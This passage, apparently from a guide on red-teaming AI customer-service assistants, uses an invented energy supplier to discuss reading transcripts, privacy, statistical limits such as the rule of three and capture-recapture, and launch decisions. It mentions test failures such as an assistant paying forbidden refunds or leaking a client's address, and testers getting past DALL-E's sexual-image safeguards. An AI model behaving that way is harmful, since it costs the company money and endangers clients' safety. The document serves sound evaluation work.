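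Reading transcripts takes time, but it can find more problems than spending the same time on extra testing. In the invented session, the testers spend about 78 hours and the two readers add 32. The readers find 22 problems that the testers did not flag. If the supplier used those 32 hours for testing instead, it could bring in five more testers and hold 50 more conversations. If those testers flagged failures at the same rate as the first twelve, they would report about eight more, many of them probably repeats, and no wrong-reason hand-overs. Kirgis and colleagues make the same argument for AI benchmarks, where they expect close reading of a few logs to be worth more than additional runs.

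Hindsight is a subtler problem. A reader who knows that the mother's pump turned out to be a feeding pump may think the assistant should have known from the first message. Purwar and Choudhary instruct their judges to assess each message using only the conversation up to that point. Human readers can follow the same rule by covering the rest of the transcript and writing down what the assistant should do next before reading on. By this rule, the assistant was reasonably unsure about the pump but should have asked. A complete transcript makes the rule easier to apply because it shows the information the assistant had at each point, such as the woman's two meter readings.

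The privacy objection is harder to answer, because a complete transcript will contain things the supplier should not keep. Giving testers invented identities helps, but a tester may still mention her own husband's illness. The logs are also worth stealing, as shown by the case of the American repair firm that exposed 54,000 chat logs. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing identifying details and restricting who can see the transcripts, and Dubois and colleagues recommend filtering out sensitive and personal information when preparing the logs.

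However, if software deletes every health detail, the oxygen concentrator disappears and readers can no longer see why the woman needed a person. The supplier should replace identifying details but keep the facts needed to judge whether the assistant was right. Each person should have their own label throughout, such as "client A" or "client B", because readers won't notice that the assistant confused two clients if both are called "client". The same substitutions have to cover account lookups, draft replies and staff notes, where a name removed from the chat may still appear.

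British data-protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and it gives health information extra protection. The invented supplier could limit access to the original transcripts to the two readers and one engineer, and delete them once the second session is over and the launch decision is final. It could keep the redacted copies while the assistant is in service, because engineers will want to replay those conversations each time they change the assistant.

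## What a session can and cannot show

One complete transcript can prove that a failure is possible. If the log shows the invented supplier's assistant giving a tester another client's address, that version can do so, however well it behaved in the other 119 conversations. A session can't prove in the same way that a failure is rare. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, draws this distinction for tools that feed random inputs to a program to find security holes. An input that exposes a hole proves that the hole exists, but a tool can run for a year and still miss a hole.

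Sometimes it is enough to know that a failure is possible. If the system could give someone's address to a violent former partner, the launch should not go ahead, however unlikely the disclosure is. Undeserved £40 refunds are different, because the supplier can afford a few and needs to know how many to expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose the second session, with the repaired assistant and twelve new testers, ends without a forbidden refund in 120 conversations. Let p be the probability that a conversation ends in one. If the conversations are independent, the chance that n of them all end without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

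(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The session's 120 conversations produced no forbidden refunds, so the upper limit on the true rate is 3/120, or 2.5%. That is equivalent to 250 forbidden refunds in 10,000 conversations. If the true rate were higher, a session of 120 conversations would have had less than a 5% chance of ending without one.

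Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when some surgeons claimed that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with 60 patients and no deaths can only rule out a death rate above about 5%.

The limit is a poor figure to put in a budget. Multiplying 250 refunds by £40 gives £10,000, which is roughly the most the evidence allows, not what the supplier should expect to pay. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the data with everything else that is known. This is difficult because the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumptions. After 120 clean conversations, two standard ways of assuming no prior knowledge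 give expected rates of 0.8% and 0.4%, so one budget is double the other. The supplier should therefore use what it does know, such as how often the first version paid undeserved refunds and what the engineers changed.

### Why 120 conversations count as 43

The calculation assumed independent conversations, but each tester held ten of them. A tester who writes politely and gives up easily will probably do so in all ten, so her tenth conversation adds less information than another tester's first.

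Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for groups of equal size:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1).

m is the number of conversations per tester, and ρ measures how alike one tester's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different testers) to 1 (identical). With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8. The 120 conversations count as 120/2.8, or about 43 independent ones, and the limit rises to 3/43, or about 7%.

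The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. Most such correlations lie between 0.00 and 0.20 in practice, according to the same article, but the range is very wide and the article concerns students in seminar groups. The limit would be 3.6% at a correlation of 0.05 and about 22% at a correlation of 1, where the session would count as only twelve conversations. The 22% comes from the exact equation because the rule of three is too rough for so few conversations. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* likewise notes that if all patients at one medical practice were identical, there would be no advantage in measuring more than one of them.

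The supplier can't estimate ρ from the refunds, because all 120 results are the same. It could try using the missed hand-overs, but twelve testers are too few for a reliable estimate. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups (here, testers), below which the usual methods understate the uncertainty.

Ignoring the correction can greatly understate the margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines a reading test that asks language models several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the margin of error about three times as wide.

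Longer sessions with the same people help only up to a point. At ρ = 0.2, the twelve testers' conversations count as at most 12/0.2 = 60 independent ones, however many they hold, so the limit can't fall below 5%. Ofcom reports that OpenAI had 50 experts test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each. With the same correlation, their conversations would count as at most 250 independent ones.

### Why the limit doesn't transfer to clients

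The rates of 2.5% and 7% can't be applied to real clients, because the test conversations were not a random sample of the ones the assistant will have after launch. The supplier deliberately chose testers who were unrepresentative. Most clients will never ask for money they aren't owed, so the real rate could be far lower. It could also be higher if one client discovers a trick and posts it online. Hand-over rates can also differ between testing and real use. In one case, the rate fell from 90% in testing to 64% among clients who swore less than the testers.

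The figures also don't show how few testers tried to get a refund. If the second session follows the first one's plan, the coordinator assigns that goal to only seven conversations. If nobody else tries and all seven attempts fail, the result is still compatible with an assistant that gives in up to 35% of the time. The supplier's testers also had only 20 minutes, and an expert told Ofcom that red teams struggle to match people who spend hours on a single system.

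Adding enough testers to solve this problem would be too expensive. To show that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 ends in a forbidden refund, the supplier would need 3,000 independent conversations with no such refund. Correcting for clustering raises that to 8,400 conversations and 840 testers. Even then, the testers would not be a sample of the supplier's clients. Sessions are good for finding failures, but the supplier will have to measure most rates some other way.

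### How much remains unfound

The first session ended with 30 failures, which the readers sorted into 16 kinds. Nine kinds appeared only once. Good–Turing estimation, a method from 1953, uses these single appearances to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind:

kinds seen once / failures seen = 9/30 = 30%.

To see why this works, suppose you hide one of the 30 failures at random. There is a 9 in 30 chance that its kind doesn't appear among the other 29. The next failure should have about the same chance of being a new kind.

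*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a mathematical guarantee for this estimate. With 30 failures and 95% confidence, it allows an error of up to 96 percentage points, so it guarantees practically nothing. The supplier would need about 2,600 failures to bring that limit down to ten points. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the estimate will usually be much closer, but the supplier should not treat 30% as a measurement.

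The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the readers listed hoists, feeding pumps and oxygen machines separately and then merged them into "equipment not recognised", three kinds seen once each would become one kind seen three times. The estimate would drop from 30% to 20% with no further testing. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) met the same problem in *Blind-Spot Mass*, where they used the method to estimate the share of situations a system will face with too little data behind them. They first sorted data from wearable motion sensors into 14 activities, then split these by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement into 78 combinations. The estimated share of poorly covered situations rose, although the recordings were the same.

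Testers who learn from their successes also distort the estimate. Suppose three of them each repeat a failure to confirm it. The number of failures seen only once falls from nine to six, the total rises to 33, and the estimate becomes 18%. Böhme found that such estimates were reasonably accurate for a testing tool that also adapts to what it finds, but he ran the tool on six programs for a combined 8.2 months, which produced far more data than a day of chatting. The supplier should leave deliberate repeats out of the count.

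Capture–recapture estimates how many kinds exist in total, by the same reasoning that the two readers used to estimate the problems they had both missed. Biologists use it to count animals, and software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate the faults left after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). Suppose the supplier divides its first twelve testers into two groups of six. The first group found 12 kinds of failure and the second found 10, with 6 in common. The first group therefore found 6 of the second group's 10, or 60%. If it also found 60% of everything there was to find, the total is

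12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The two groups together found 16, so four kinds remain.

The estimate of four undiscovered kinds of failure is probably too low, because some kinds are harder to find than others. Suppose there are really 30 kinds, and each group has an 80% chance of finding each of 8 easy ones and a 20% chance of finding each of 22 hard ones. On average, each group would find about 11 kinds, with 6 in common, and the formula would give a total of about 19. The supplier would see nearly the same results, but 14 kinds would remain undiscovered instead of four. Most of the overlap comes from the easy failures, which makes the search look more thorough than it was.

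Tests on real software data gave similar results. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared estimates from several versions of the method with the actual number of defects and found that the estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version is accurate enough with fewer than four. The supplier's two groups count as two inspectors. The supplier could instead treat each tester as a separate inspector, which requires more complicated formulas but uses more of the evidence.

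The estimate can also be too high if the groups look for different things. If one group had mostly medical cases and the other mostly refunds, they might find only two kinds in common, and the formula would give 60. The supplier should therefore assign testers to the groups at random and give both groups the same mix of goals.

If no tester would think of an electric hoist, a failure involving one cannot appear in the session, and neither estimate can allow for it. Böhme's estimates likewise cover only what the testing tool could reach. Both estimates also count a minor failure, such as writing a limerick, the same as a serious one, such as leaking an address. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting situations by the harm they could cause. The supplier could at least repeat the calculations for critical and serious failures alone, though it would have even fewer cases to work with.

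### Does red teaming reassure more than it protects?

A company can truthfully announce that outside experts tested its assistant, regardless of what they found or how the company responded. Feffer and colleagues ask in the title of a 2024 paper whether red teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater". The supplier's announcement could mention 12 independent testers and 120 conversations but leave out the 30 failures.

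Critics point out that reviewers miss harmful replies, and one person told Ofcom that red teamers often reach a saturation point after 20 hours of reading. Each of the supplier's two readers spends 16 hours on the transcripts, which is close to that point. Fixes may also fail. Ofcom cites a 2023 study by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which chatbots from OpenAI and Google produced false stories as readily as they had five months earlier, although both companies had reportedly strengthened their safeguards. Companies often keep their findings private, so outsiders can't tell whether an exercise was thorough or token.

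Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025). They found that most exercises consist of prompting a system to see whether it misbehaves. They consider this valuable but too narrow, because failures usually have human and organisational causes as well as technical ones. For example, the supplier's testers could pass a hundred ventilator users to the separate test queue and never learn that the real queue closes at six o'clock.

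Like Majumdar and colleagues, Singh and colleagues object that the testing happens after a company has built the system, too late for the public to have a say in whether or how to build it. An ordinary client who thinks that people in debt should always speak to a person can say so in her notes, but nobody has asked her to make that decision. The supplier could have consulted a carers' group a year earlier.

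Practitioners concede much of this. Ahmad and colleagues say that red teaming is not a complete solution, that its findings go out of date, and that it needs thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold companies to account. They mainly reply that it has led to fixes. Testers of DALL-E found a way of describing pictures that got past the safeguards against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those safeguards before release. The company also turns findings into automatic tests. For DALL-E 3, it used testers' prompts as examples for creating a larger set of artificial ones, so it could check for the same weakness again with little effort.

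This reply is good evidence that outside testers find problems and that a company sometimes acts on them. It is weaker evidence that this makes a system safer, because it comes from the company, which didn't say how well the repairs held up. In July 2024 Ofcom was still asking the industry for more examples of findings that had led to safeguards "which were then proven to make a model safer", though it thinks red teaming has significant potential as one method among several.

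The critics seem to me right about the announcements and less persuasive about the testing itself.

A transcript that shows a leaked address is evidence, whatever the supplier's motives for holding the session. The public can't judge from an announcement whether anyone acted on that evidence. The supplier could address that doubt by publishing its release criteria, the number of failures at each severity level and the decision it made.

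### When findings changed a launch

The clearest test of whether a company takes its findings seriously is whether they have ever led it to delay or cancel a launch. Ofcom reports that companies have periodically delayed releases or restricted access after red teaming. It gives the example of OpenAI, which limited the release of Voice Engine, a tool that creates synthetic speech, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse.

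Voice Engine differs greatly from a billing assistant because criminals have an obvious use for a convincing imitation of a voice. There is less public evidence about customer-service assistants. Red teaming led the GOV.UK Chat team to add a filter but did not cancel the launch. Cancelled launches are easy to overlook because a company that abandons an assistant during testing has little reason to disclose it. The published cases therefore show that findings can change a decision, but not how often they do.

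### Changes that reopen the question

Test results apply to the version that the testers used. Ofcom advises a new assessment after every major change, because each adjustment alters the chance of harmful output. After such a change, the count of conversations used for the rule of three restarts at zero. The supplier can't add the first session's conversations to the second's and claim 240, because half of them were with the earlier version.

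Small changes don't all need a full session:

| Change | What could go wrong | Smallest sensible retest |
|---|---|---|
| A new language model | It hands over much more or less readily | A full session with new testers |
| A new instruction | A rule about feeding pumps also catches heat pumps | Replay stored conversations, then have new testers try similar cases |
| A new document | A page about night tariffs changes the answer to an old question | Replay conversations that now retrieve the page, and test questions about it |
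| A refund limit of £200 instead of £50 | An old weakness costs four times as much | Repeat the refund goals with ordinary, confused and hostile clients |

In the last row, the assistant may behave exactly as before, but a failure the supplier had judged tolerable could become one that should stop the launch.

Repairs still need to be tested by new testers as well as by replays, and the list of 16 kinds of failure from the first session makes the new testers' results more informative. Suppose the new testers find five kinds of failure, and one is on the list, which means its repair didn't work. Either the first testers missed the other four or the repairs created them, and engineers can find out which by replaying those conversations several times on the old version. If most of the four also occur there, the first session was less thorough than it seemed. Otherwise, the repairs are causing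 new failures.

### Turning results into a launch decision

Ofcom recommends setting safety thresholds and keeping open the option of cancelling a release or limiting it to a few trusted users. The supplier can combine this with its existing criteria by agreeing on the consequences before the second session:

- A critical failure, or a near miss that could have caused critical harm, stops the launch until engineers have repaired the cause and new testers have held another session.
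- If the only forbidden payments or near misses involve refunds, the supplier may launch without the power to pay refunds, once new testers have tried that version.
- If the assistant misses any other criterion, it goes back to the engineers.
- If it meets all of them, it goes to a small share of clients first.

The second rule is useful because it lets managers do something other than cancel the launch or argue with the result. An assistant that explains bills and passes refund requests to staff is still worth having.

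The supplier requires at least 38 hand-overs in 40 conversations that call for one. An assistant that passes with exactly 38 could still be missing about 15% of such conversations, even if all 40 were independent, so the last rule doesn't allow an immediate full launch.

A limited release can measure rates that a session can't, because the clients are real. GOV.UK Chat's gradual release allowed its team to measure such rates. The invented supplier could open the assistant to a random 1% of clients and have staff approve every refund before it is paid. If staff find no forbidden refund in the first 3,000 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate. Clustering matters less than in a session, since most clients will have only one conversation. But these clients never agreed to be testers, so the supplier should tell them that the assistant is new and give them an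 easy way to reach a person. It should also set the release's limits in advance.

Rare and dangerous cases are the hardest to measure. If one client in 200 depends on powered medical equipment, 3,000 conversations will include about 15 such clients. Even if the assistant hands all 15 over to staff, it could still be missing up to 18% of such clients. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 medical conversations, or 60,000 conversations in all, and someone would have to check the rest for mentions of a machine that the assistant had overlooked. Until then, the supplier can send clients whose accounts already record medical equipment straight to its staff, and keep testing the assistant with people who know what families call the machines.
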